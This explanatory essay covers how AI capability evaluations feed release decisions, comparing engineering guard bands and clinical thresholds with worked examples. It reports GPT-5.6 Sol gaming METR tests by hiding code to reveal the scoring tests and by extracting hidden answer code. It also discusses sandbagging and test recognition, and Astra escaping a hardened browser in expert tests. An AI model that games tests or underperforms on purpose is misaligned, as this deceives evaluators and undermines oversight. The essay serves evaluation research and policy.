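METR published an update to its tests on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*), so the 16-hour limit applies to the earlier suite. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. This is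 some evidence that the older, automatically scored tasks overstated models' research ability.

### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol result

A model can also get a high score without doing the task. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids, and it looks for evidence of this in the records of the runs. An automatic monitor flagged 27 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 385 runs, and human reviewers confirmed 14 as cheating. METR normally scores such runs as failures. Scoring them as successes would have raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 3 hours 50 minutes. This would not have changed METR's conclusion, because it considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for the model to pose the catastrophic risks it was assessing.

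In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Suppose a safety framework required extra protections for models with a time horizon of 40 hours or more, roughly a working week. This threshold is hypothetical, but the estimates come from METR.

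| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Against a 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | below |
| Discarded | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | above |
| Scored as successes | over 270 hours | none given | above |

The model and its runs are the same in every row. An evaluator who scored cheating as failure would report that the model needed no extra protections, while one who discarded the runs with cheating would report that it did. Even the lowest estimate's interval reaches 40 hours, so a company would also need a rule for what to do when an interval reaches the company's limit.

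None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so scoring the run as a failure can understate its ability. Scoring it as a success credits a different skill, which may be relevant if the threat is hacking but does not show that the model can do research. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

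Choosing the treatment in advance would stop a company from picking the row that suits it, but it would not make the estimate reliable. METR's standard treatment gave 11.3 hours, but METR still declined to call any of the three figures a robust measurement. It believes prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Testers could therefore fix the bugs, state the rules more clearly and run the tasks again.

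METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not much more capable than its competitors. This is reasonable, but OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, and a trend does not reliably predict the capability of a model that departs from it.

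### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in real use. Evaluators look for signs of either in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR's monitor flagged seven GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs as possible sandbagging, but human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. The monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it could miss real cases too.

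A lack of such signs is also hard to interpret. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the model may be worse at recognising tests, or may recognise them without mentioning it. METR did see substantial reasoning about the test environment in its own runs.

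Evidence from outside the test helps more. A score well below the model's results on similar benchmarks, or below what its developer expected from the computing power used in training, is a reason to suspect sandbagging. OpenAI also replays real users' conversations with an older model and has the new model respond, which makes the test look more like ordinary use. If the model behaves worse there than in a standard test, the standard test's result was probably too favourable.

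### The tested version and the released version

Developers often keep changing a model while outsiders test it. METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. OpenAI confirmed on 11 November that the second version was final, then warned the next day that a bug might have affected the results. METR collected new data and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. If OpenAI had not mentioned the bug, METR might have published results for a faulty model.

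Obvious signs of this problem include mismatched version names or dates and an unexplained difference between results from two test sessions. Safeguards, tools and computing budgets can also differ. Some differences are deliberate. METR, for example, had access to both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one with some protections removed. Results from such a version, like those from AISI's Zero Energy runs, do not show what ordinary users could obtain.

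### A laboratory trial with novices

Trials with people avoid some of these problems because they measure uplift more directly, but they can also mislead. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, with harmless substitutes for a dangerous virus.

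The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) succeeded. The difference was not statistically significant.

The models may still have given some uplift. A non-significant result means that chance could easily have produced a difference of this size, but with only nine successes in total, chance could also have hidden a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. They calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Doubling the odds would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 12%, an uplift of nearly 6 percentage points. In the earlier hacking example, an uplift of 4 points was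 enough to rule out open release, so a trial of this size would probably miss an effect that could change a decision.

Other results point to some uplift. In an analysis devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and even slight harm, but they estimated the probability of some benefit at about 85%. A fivefold uplift for novices with these models is unlikely, since it is well above the interval. People with AI also did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones.

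The models in the trial were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and OpenAI's o3 and other models from the same period. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended. Developers have since released several generations of more capable models, and people have had more practice using them. Both changes could increase uplift, so a company can't use the trial to show that a model from late 2026 is safe. Hong and colleagues say the trial may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

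But better benchmark scores don't prove that uplift has grown either. In a METR (2026) post, one of the trial's researchers notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices with access to o3 and similar models still rarely completed the core tasks. They had trouble getting correct DNA sequences from the models, and 40% never uploaded an image to a model. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

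No newer laboratory trial of this kind seems to have appeared. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still cites the 153-person trial for laboratory work. On computer-based biology tasks, it reports a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also found that AI helped novices outperform experts on some of these tasks. These results are consistent with the trial, because a person can know what to do and still fail to grow cells. They would justify more concern about planning an attack than about the laboratory work.

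### What an evaluator's report must state

Two reporting standards already cover some of what a decision-maker needs. METR (2025) describes STREAM, on the information companies should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous, and AEF-1, on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. STREAM currently concentrates on chemical and biological weapons. Before anyone restricts a model because of an evaluator's report, or releases one because of it, the report must state:

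- **The claim:** what the evaluator believes the model can or can't do, and which broader claims the test does not support.
- **The model:** the exact version, tools and safeguards tested, and any known differences from the version that people will use.
- **Elicitation:** the prompts, scaffolds, extra training and computing budget, and whether scores were still rising when testing stopped.
- **The sample:** the number of tasks and of runs per task, with an interval for the result. A trial with people must also state how large an effect it could reliably detect.
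- **Realism:** how the tasks differ from the real activity, and whether those differences probably make the score too high or too low.
- **The ceiling:** the highest ability that the test can measure reliably, and whether faulty tasks caused any of the failures.
- **Cheating:** how testers looked for it, how often they found it, and what the result would be under each defensible way of scoring it.
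- **Test recognition:** what signs testers looked for, and whether they could read the model's reasoning.
- **The cut-off:** the success rate or threshold used, the reason for it, and whether the evaluator chose it before seeing the results.
- **Independence:** who paid for the work, which facts the evaluator took from the developer without checking, and who could edit or block publication.

A developer's control over what an evaluator publishes matters even when the evaluator is reputable. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

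## How engineering and clinical measurement turn results into decisions

Even a complete evaluation report doesn't settle what to do about a result near a threshold. Engineers and doctors faced this problem long before AI developers did, and their methods differ. Engineers compare a measurement with a fixed limit and handle the uncertainty with a rule chosen in advance. Doctors use a test result to revise the probability that a patient is ill, then weigh the harm of missing the illness against the harm of treating someone who doesn't have it.

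### Limits and guard bands

The main international guide to the engineering method is JCGM 106:2012, the work of a joint committee of eight international organisations. It appears both as OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, and as ISO/IEC's *Role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment* (2012), from two of the main standards bodies. Conformity assessment means deciding whether a product or system meets a stated requirement. The method in JCGM 106 needs:

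- a single quantity, defined precisely enough to have essentially one true value, such as the concentration of mercury in a sample of waste water;
- a tolerance limit, which is the highest or lowest true value permitted, such as 10 nanograms of mercury per litre;
- a measurement with a stated uncertainty;
- a decision rule for how that uncertainty affects acceptance or rejection.

The simplest decision rule accepts any item whose measured value is within the tolerance limit. Near the limit, this rule is little better than chance, because when the measured value is exactly on the limit, the true value is about as likely to be over it as under it. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026), a paper on approving manufacturing processes, proves that even with large samples, such a rule accepts a process lying exactly on the limit only about half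 the time.

To make false acceptance rarer, engineers set a stricter limit for measured values than for true ones:

acceptance limit = tolerance limit − guard band.

The guard band is subtracted from an upper tolerance limit and added to a lower one. A common guard band is two standard uncertainties, where the standard uncertainty describes the typical size of the measurement's error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an accepted item has at most a 2.3% chance of being over an upper tolerance limit.

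JCGM 106 uses "consumer's risk" for the chance of accepting an item that fails a requirement, because consumers often bear the consequences. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting an item that meets the requirement. A wider guard band lowers the consumer's risk but raises the producer's, while better measurement can lower both.

Engineers can also put the guard band on the other side of the limit, which protects the producer. OIML's guide gives the example of police using a radar with a 2% uncertainty on a road with a speed limit of 100 km/h. If they issue tickets only for measured speeds of 107 km/h or more, there is at least a 99.9% chance that a ticketed driver was speeding. This kind of rule suits an authority that wants clear evidence before it penalises someone. The guide describes the choice of tolerance and acceptance limits as "business or policy decisions" that depend on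 the consequences, and it does not prescribe which error to guard against.

### A model that scores 44% against a limit of 50%

Suppose a company will release a model openly only if its true success rate on a set of hacking tasks is at most 50%, and the model succeeds in 44 of 100 runs.

JCGM 106 mainly covers single items measured on a continuous scale, but Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024), in *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012*, apply it to batches of products. Inspectors estimate the proportion of defective items from a sample, so the uncertainty comes from sampling. A success rate over repeated runs has the same structure. Its standard error, which serves as the standard uncertainty, is

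√(0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

A two-error guard band is therefore 10 points wide, and the acceptance limit is 50 − 10 = 40%. The model scored 44%, so the company doesn't accept it for open release. Other decision rules would give a different answer.

| Decision rule | Highest score accepted | Chance that a model with that score is over the 50% limit | Model scoring 44% |
|---|---|---|---|
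| Two-error guard band, protecting the public | 40% | 2.3% | not accepted |
| One-error guard band, protecting the public | 45% | 16% | accepted |
| No guard band | 50% | 50% | accepted |
| Two-error guard band, protecting the company | 60% | 98% | accepted |

Under the strictest rule, the company probably rejects a model that meets the requirement. With no other information, a score of 44% gives about an 89% chance that the true rate is within the limit. A model with a true rate of exactly 44% would fail this test roughly three times out of four. If the company wants fewer wrongful rejections, it can add more runs. With 280 runs, the guard band shrinks to 6 points and a score of 44% passes.

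The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task often aren't. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint about tests in which evaluators act as attackers, gives the standard correction. Evaluators divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of related attempts in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. If the 100 runs were ten attempts at each of ten tasks, a correlation of only 0.1 would make them equivalent to about 53 independent runs. The standard error would rise to nearly 7 points, and the acceptance limit would fall to about 36%.

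A guard band covers only the errors included in the uncertainty estimate. JCGM 106 assumes that engineers have already corrected for every significant systematic effect they recognise, which AI evaluators can seldom do. Suppose a second model scores 38% with the evaluators' tools but would score 52% with better ones. It passes, although its full ability exceeds the limit. More runs with the same tools would only make the wrong answer look more certain. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that repeating a measurement reduces random error but not systematic bias, and recommends independent measurements with different instruments. For an AI evaluator, that could mean asking a second team to build its own tools and tasks.

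*Safety Cases* (2024) proposes a margin that deals more directly with weak elicitation. Evaluators give the model easier versions of a dangerous task. If the model fails these as well, modest improvements in tools are unlikely to make it dangerous. Gekker and colleagues also recommend testing within some margin of the critical level as well as at it. How wide the margin should be depends on how much tools will improve, which nobody can calculate from the test data.

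### Sensitivity, specificity and the treatment threshold

Doctors often use imperfect tests to judge whether a patient has a particular disease. A test's sensitivity is the share of ill people it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Neither alone gives the probability that a particular patient is ill, because that also depends on the prior probability, meaning the probability before the test.

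The prior probability can matter more than the quality of the test. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) considers a detector of AI-generated essays with 95% sensitivity and specificity. If about 1% of the essays come from AI, only about 16% of the flagged essays do. The rest are false alarms from the much larger number of human writers.

Bayes' rule combines the prior with the result. After a negative test,

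probability of illness = prior × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ [prior × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prior) × specificity].

A doctor also needs to know how high this probability must be to justify treatment. Pauker and Kassirer, two American physicians, worked this out in the 1970s. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who is ill and C the cost of treating one who is well. At a probability of illness p, treatment has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The two are equal at the treatment threshold:

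p* = C ÷ (B + C).

The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above the threshold p*. If the benefit of treating a sick patient is nine times the harm of treating a healthy one, p* is 10%, so treatment can make sense for a patient who is probably well.

An unlikely diagnosis can matter more than the most likely one if its consequences are severe enough. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) gives the example of a patient with chest discomfort who has a 52% chance of a digestive problem and a 4% chance of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery. In its illustrative figures, about 56 of 1,000 such patients would die or have a cardiac arrest within 30 days. Dissection would account for 20 of these, and digestive problems for fewer than one. An AI evaluator who reports only that a model "probably lacks" a dangerous capability leaves out the less likely but more serious possibility,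 as a doctor would by reporting only the digestive problem.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the treatment threshold as one of the most important advances in medical decision-making. It also reports that doctors have not used the threshold widely, partly because the values it gives often look implausible compared with those doctors actually follow. The paper's own version of the model includes the patient's values. For example, a patient who fears bleeding more than another clot should require a higher probability of a clot before taking a blood thinner.

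### A negative result with two different priors

The same method can guide a decision about an AI model. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model can give novices serious help with a biological weapon. They test for this capability with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and the result is negative. The company judges that releasing a dangerous model would be 19 times as bad as restricting a harmless one.

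Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and the test would miss 40 of them. It would clear 720 of the 800 harmless models. So 40 of the 760 models with a negative result would be dangerous, or about 5.3%.

Restriction plays the part of treatment. Its benefit when the model is dangerous is 19, and its cost when the model is harmless is 1, which gives

p* = 1 ÷ (19 + 1) = 5%.

The remaining probability of 5.3% is above the threshold, so the company should restrict the model despite the negative result. With a prior of 10%, the test would have missed 20 dangerous models and cleared 810 harmless ones. The remaining probability would then be 2.4%, and the company should release the model.

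The first of these decisions is very close. It would be reversed by a prior of 19%, which would leave a probability just under 5%, or by a judgment that wrongful release is 17 times as bad as needless restriction. Nobody can estimate either input that precisely, so the company should not claim that the test proved the restriction necessary.

With a prior of 20%, this test couldn't have changed the decision, because a positive result would also have led to restriction. Pauker and Kassirer addressed this situation in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) by adding a lower threshold, below which a doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and an upper one, above which the doctor should treat without testing. For the AI test, ignoring its cost, these thresholds are priors of about 0.7% and 19%. A company that starts at 20% needs a better test. With a sensitivity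 of 90%, a negative result would lower the probability to 2.7%, and the company could release the model.

The definition of "dangerous" also needs care. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against defining a disease by the outcome its treatment should prevent, because the calculation then counts that outcome twice. A company would make this mistake if it called a model dangerous only when it was going to cause severe harm, and then included the severity and likelihood of that harm again in the expected harm from release. It can avoid this by defining "dangerous" as having a particular capability, such as being able to help a novice complete certain steps.

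### Finding the inputs for an AI test

Medical researchers can measure a test's sensitivity and specificity on patients whose condition they know. Some diseases have a confirmatory test, which *Adversarial and Amiable Inference in Medical Diagnosis, Reliability, and Survival Analysis* (2017) describes as performing perfectly. No such test exists to show that an AI model lacks a capability, since someone may always find a better way to elicit it.

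As a substitute, Kaur proposes a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. Evaluators run their procedure on it and record how often they find the capability. Developers routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but almost never report the detection rate, and without that rate nobody can tell how strongly a negative result suggests that the capability is absent. Evaluators also need models that lack the capability, because a procedure that flags 90% of dangerous models isn't much use if it also flags 85% of harmless ones.

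A handful of reference models gives only a rough estimate of a test's sensitivity. If the 80% sensitivity in the example came from detecting the capability in 8 of 10 reference models, the 95% interval would run from 44% to 97%. At 44%, with a prior of 10%, a negative result would leave a 6.5% probability that the model has the capability, and the company should restrict it after all. The evaluators will also overestimate the test's sensitivity if the new model recognises the test and underperforms while the reference models don't.

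Sensitivity can be very low for rare failures. Kaur uses the example of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that gives a harmful answer to one request in 100 would almost certainly give at least one during the test. A model that does so for one request in 10,000 would give none about 95% of the time, so the test's sensitivity to that model is about 5%. That failure rate could still matter if millions of people use the model.

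Running several tests helps less than it seems to, because tests that rely on similar prompts may miss the same models. In the example with a prior of 20%, a second negative result would reduce the probability from 5.3% to 1.2% if the second test were equally good and fully independent. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) examines the effect of correlation for a company that is choosing among 500 saved versions of a model and requires a version to pass 12 tests. About 2% of the versions are good enough to release. Each test misses a flawed version 30% of the time and wrongly fails a good one 5% of the time. About 94% of the versions that pass are good if the tests have a correlation of 0.2, but only about 62% are if the correlation is 0.4.

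Adding more tests is an inefficient remedy. In a related calculation, Pollanen finds that a company needs 8 independent tests for 99% of the passing versions to be good, but 5,182 tests if the correlation is 0.5. With that many tests, it would reject more than nine out of ten good versions. These figures come from a mathematical model with assumed error rates, so they don't describe any real company's tests, but they show that a company should measure the correlation before it relies on a long list of passes.

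The prior is even harder to estimate. A doctor can often count how many similar patients turned out to be ill, but there are few frontier models, and a new one usually differs from earlier ones in the abilities that evaluators want to test. Evaluators can look at the model's predecessor, its scores on related benchmarks and the long-term trend, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Two careful teams could still choose priors of 10% and 20%, and in the example above they would reach opposite decisions from the same test result.

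### Similar mathematics, different institutions

The two methods are mathematically close. JCGM 106 itself uses Bayes' rule to update what engineers knew before the measurement. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) derives an engineering approval rule by minimising the expected cost of mistakes. A company should accept a manufacturing process only if the probability that it falls short of the standard is no more than

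cost of false rejection ÷ (cost of false acceptance + cost of false rejection).

This is the treatment threshold with different names for the harms. Every guard band therefore implies a judgment about how much worse false acceptance is than false rejection, even if no one has stated it. A guard band of two standard errors, with its maximum risk of 2.3%, makes sense if false acceptance is about 43 times as bad as false rejection. With the ratio of 19 from the biological example, the guard band would be 1.64 standard errors and the acceptance limit for the hacking test would be about 42%, so the model that scored 44% would still fail.

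The larger differences concern what people measure and how they organise the decision.

| | Engineering | Clinical practice | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people measure | one defined quantity | signs of a condition, from several kinds of evidence | clear success rates, but often as a stand-in for a vaguely defined capability |
| Source of the limit | a contract, standard or regulation that exists before the measurement | the benefits and harms of treatment, and the patient's values | mostly the developer's own framework, usually in words |
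| Context and history | affect the decision only in ways that the rule provides for | expected to change the decision | matter greatly, because risk depends on users, safeguards and alternatives |
| Calibration | comparison with recognised reference standards | studies of patients whose condition researchers know | few reference models and no common standard |
| Who answers for the decision | whoever set the limit and chose the rule, with the laboratory answering for the measurement | the clinician, to the patient and the profession, and sometimes in court | usually executives of the company that wants to release the model |

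AI evaluation falls furthest short of engineering in defining the quantity to be measured. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, found widespread weaknesses in how well they measure what they are supposed to. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes many safety benchmarks as "a *proxy-of-a-proxy*", because their designers turn an abstract idea of safety into a set of prompts, then reduce the model's answers to a score. Of the safety benchmarks it surveyed, 68% used single, isolated exchanges, unlike most real use in settings where safety matters.

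Even a precise limit is of little use without a way to measure whether it has been reached. Stelling and colleagues noted that Anthropic had set a fairly exact number for what would count as a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, but hadn't indicated how it would measure the acceleration.

Calibration is also weak in AI evaluation. A laboratory can trace the reading on its scales through a chain of comparisons to a recognised standard, with a stated uncertainty at each step, but AI evaluators have no such standard for hacking ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that measurement of AI risk generally lacks standardisation, repeatability and precision, and that improving it would reduce the need for large safety margins. Greater precision had the same effect in the hacking example, where increasing the number of runs from 100 to 280 narrowed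 the guard band from 10 points to 6.

### Which method suits which test

Little published work applies either method to decisions about frontier AI, and no work appears to compare the two for that purpose. Kaur comes closest to the clinical method. Under that preprint's rule, a company should deploy a model only if the odds that it is unsafe are no more than 1 ÷ L, where L is how many times worse it is to deploy an unsafe model than to delay needlessly. If L is 19, the highest acceptable odds are 1 to 19, a probability of 5%, which matches the treatment threshold above.

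Other attempts borrow parts of the clinical approach. Pollanen draws on medical research about combining imperfect tests. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) defines the sensitivity of a dangerous capability test as the rate at which it detects that a system can reach a given level of danger, but only within a theoretical model. Jeong (2026), in *Model Medicine*, proposes a whole clinical science of AI models, with benchmarks as diagnostic tests. Jeong says that much of it is untested and that the part on treatment is "entirely theoretical". The proposal is also mainly about finding and correcting faults in models rather than deciding who may use them.

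On the engineering side, *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) applies the guard bands of JCGM 106 to the roll-out of an AI system that uses sensors underground. One of the system's error rates would be 55.8% if it guessed at random. The paper's rule sets the ceiling at half of that, 27.9%, and requires the 95th percentile of the error rate over repeated trials to stay below it. The rule is clear and anyone can check it, but its margin is fixed at half the chance rate regardless of the uncertainty, whereas a two-error guard band narrows as measurement improves.

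*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) associates the methods of physical measurement with hardware, such as the amount of computing, and those of psychological testing with behaviour, such as whether a model schemes against its developers. For release decisions, the line could reasonably be drawn elsewhere, because some tests of behaviour produce a quantity that suits the engineering method. If a company fixes a set of attacks and the number of attempts, the share of jailbreaks that get past its filters has a definite value. Evaluators can estimate that share from a sample, calculate a standard error and compare the estimate with a limit. They can repeat the test after every update to check whether the company's safeguards have got worse. The result applies only to attacks like those in the set.

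The clinical method is better suited to deciding whether a model has a dangerous capability at all. The evidence is usually a mixture of benchmark scores, expert opinion, small trials and signs that the model recognised the test. No single quantity summarises it, but experts can still use each piece to move a probability up or down. The consequences of each decision also depend on context. If a similar model is already free, restricting a new one prevents less harm, so B falls and the threshold rises, whereas a fixed limit on a test score would stay the same.

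### Two kinds of abuse

The strongest reason for engineering discipline is that, like setting thresholds early, it leaves a company less room to change its mind. If the company publishes the guard band along with the limit, an outsider with the score can work out what the company should do. Companies that use the same rule also treat similar models alike, so a cautious company is less likely to lose customers to a careless one.

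A company can abuse this discipline by applying the rule to a bad test. It can pick tasks that its model happens to do poorly on, or put little effort into elicitation, and then report a correct calculation. It can also retest until it gets a pass. A model exactly at the 50% limit has about a 2.3% chance of passing the two-error test once, but about a 21% chance if the company runs the whole test ten times and reports the best result. A company may also overstate what a pass means, for example by advertising a model as "safe" because it met a limit on one set of hacking tasks.

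Clinical judgment can use evidence that no rule anticipated. An expert reading test records may notice that a model failed only because a tool was broken, or that it proposed something dangerous that the scoring ignored. To set a treatment threshold, a company must also state how harmful releasing a dangerous model would be relative to restricting a safe one, which is a more honest basis for a decision than a 50% cutoff chosen because it is a round number.

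The corresponding abuse is to choose the inputs after deciding on the answer. In the biological example, a company that wants to release its model can lower the prior from 20% to 19%. An official who wants to restrict a model whose remaining risk is 2.4% can claim that wrongful release would be 50 times as harmful as needless restriction, which lowers the threshold to 2%. Both would sound like careful experts, and it would be hard to prove either wrong.

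Medical judgment is constrained partly by rules for producing evidence. Kaur recalls that regulators once accepted small drug trials as evidence of safety if no side effects were observed. After disasters such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, they came to require trials large enough to detect harm, with plans registered in advance. Doctors still decide how to treat individual patients, but they now have better evidence. Anyone who cites clinical judgment as a reason for flexibility in decisions about AI should accept equally strict rules for evidence.

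For AI, that would mean recording the prior, the cost ratio and the test's measured sensitivity before anyone sees the result, preferably with different people supplying each. The experts could still depart from the calculation, but they would have to explain why. A company could also apply fixed limits and guard bands to what it can measure well, such as the rate at which attacks get past its filters. Pollanen points out that in release tests, a good overall result shouldn't excuse failing a mandatory requirement. Under that rule, a company couldn't release a model whose filters let through more attacks than the limit allows, even if the estimated probability of danger was low.

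## Deciding when the evidence is uncertain

Even careful evaluations sometimes neither show that a model has crossed a threshold nor rule it out. The company then needs to choose whether to restrict the model only if someone shows that it has crossed the threshold, or to restrict it by default unless someone shows that it hasn't.

This choice affects a wide range of results. In the earlier hacking example, where the limit is 50%, the two defaults give opposite answers for every score between 40% and 60%.

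### Who has to prove what

If a company waits for proof of danger before restricting a model, whoever wants the restriction has to supply that proof. That is usually the safety staff, or outsiders who depend on the company for access to the model. Poor testing then favours release, because a team that elicits a model's capabilities badly won't find much danger. Wrongly releasing a model mainly harms the victims of the resulting attacks, who had no say in the decision. The company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that people have already downloaded.

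If a company requires proof of safety, the people who want to release the model have to provide it. This is reasonable because they also control the testing budget and most of the evidence. But unnecessary restrictions do harm too. Customers lose useful abilities, security teams lose a tool for finding flaws before attackers do, and the company loses revenue and computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

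Nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability, so a company that insists on proof of safety may end up treating every new model as dangerous. Outsiders then learn little about any particular model from its classification, and the decision depends almost entirely on how well the safeguards work.

Either default needs a stated standard of proof. "Cannot rule out" could mean a 40% or a 1% chance that a model is over the threshold, and developers rarely say which they mean. OpenAI comes closer to a usable rule in its internal monitoring. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

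### Precaution from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-6 Astra

Precautionary classification means treating a model as past a threshold because the evidence cannot rule it out. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft of the model. All its earlier models had used the baseline protections of ASL-2. Anthropic acknowledged in *Activating ASL-3 protections* that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the higher standard. Its policy at the time required that standard if a model had reached a capability threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it.

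The evidence included a trial of how much Opus 4 helped people plan a biological attack. Anthropic describes the trial in the Opus 4 system card, the document that reports the model's tests and safeguards. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63% (each plus or minus 13 percentage points). The uplift was therefore about 2.5 times. Anthropic had calculated that an uplift of 5 times or more would bring significant additional risk, and that 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable.

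Opus 4's result was below the lower figure, but Anthropic still considered it too close to clear the model. The margins support that decision, because the true uplift would be about 3.8 times if each average were wrong by half its margin in the unfavourable direction.

The precaution may still have been unnecessary. The later laboratory trial with 153 novices included models from the Opus 4 series and found no significant advantage on the core tasks, although it was too small to rule out a meaningful one. Preparation made the decision easier. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began work on the ASL-3 measures before it needed them, because it expected that a model released soon after Claude Sonnet 3.7 might reach the threshold.

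In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI set out how it would strengthen its safeguards. The next month it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate software for its user. OpenAI treated the model as High and switched on the corresponding safeguards, although, according to the system card, it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

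In cybersecurity, OpenAI adopted the presumption before it had a particular model to apply it to. By December 2025 it was already planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025). In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In the system card, OpenAI again cited a lack of definitive evidence and said it could not rule the capability out. Adopting the presumption early gave OpenAI time to build safeguards and left less room for wishful readings of the results, but it also made the results matter less.

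Further testing resolved the uncertainty about GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, then designated the model Critical.

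Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but this was not enough for that designation because the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

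A working attack, unlike a benchmark score, proves that an ability exists. But OpenAI described only two hardened targets, so its experts still had to judge whether these results met the Critical threshold, which requires exploits in "many" systems or a complete novel attack. Astra's later result on AISI's Zero Energy network somewhat supports that judgment.

The early precaution was worthwhile in this case. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have spent more than three weeks developing a Critical model under weaker controls.

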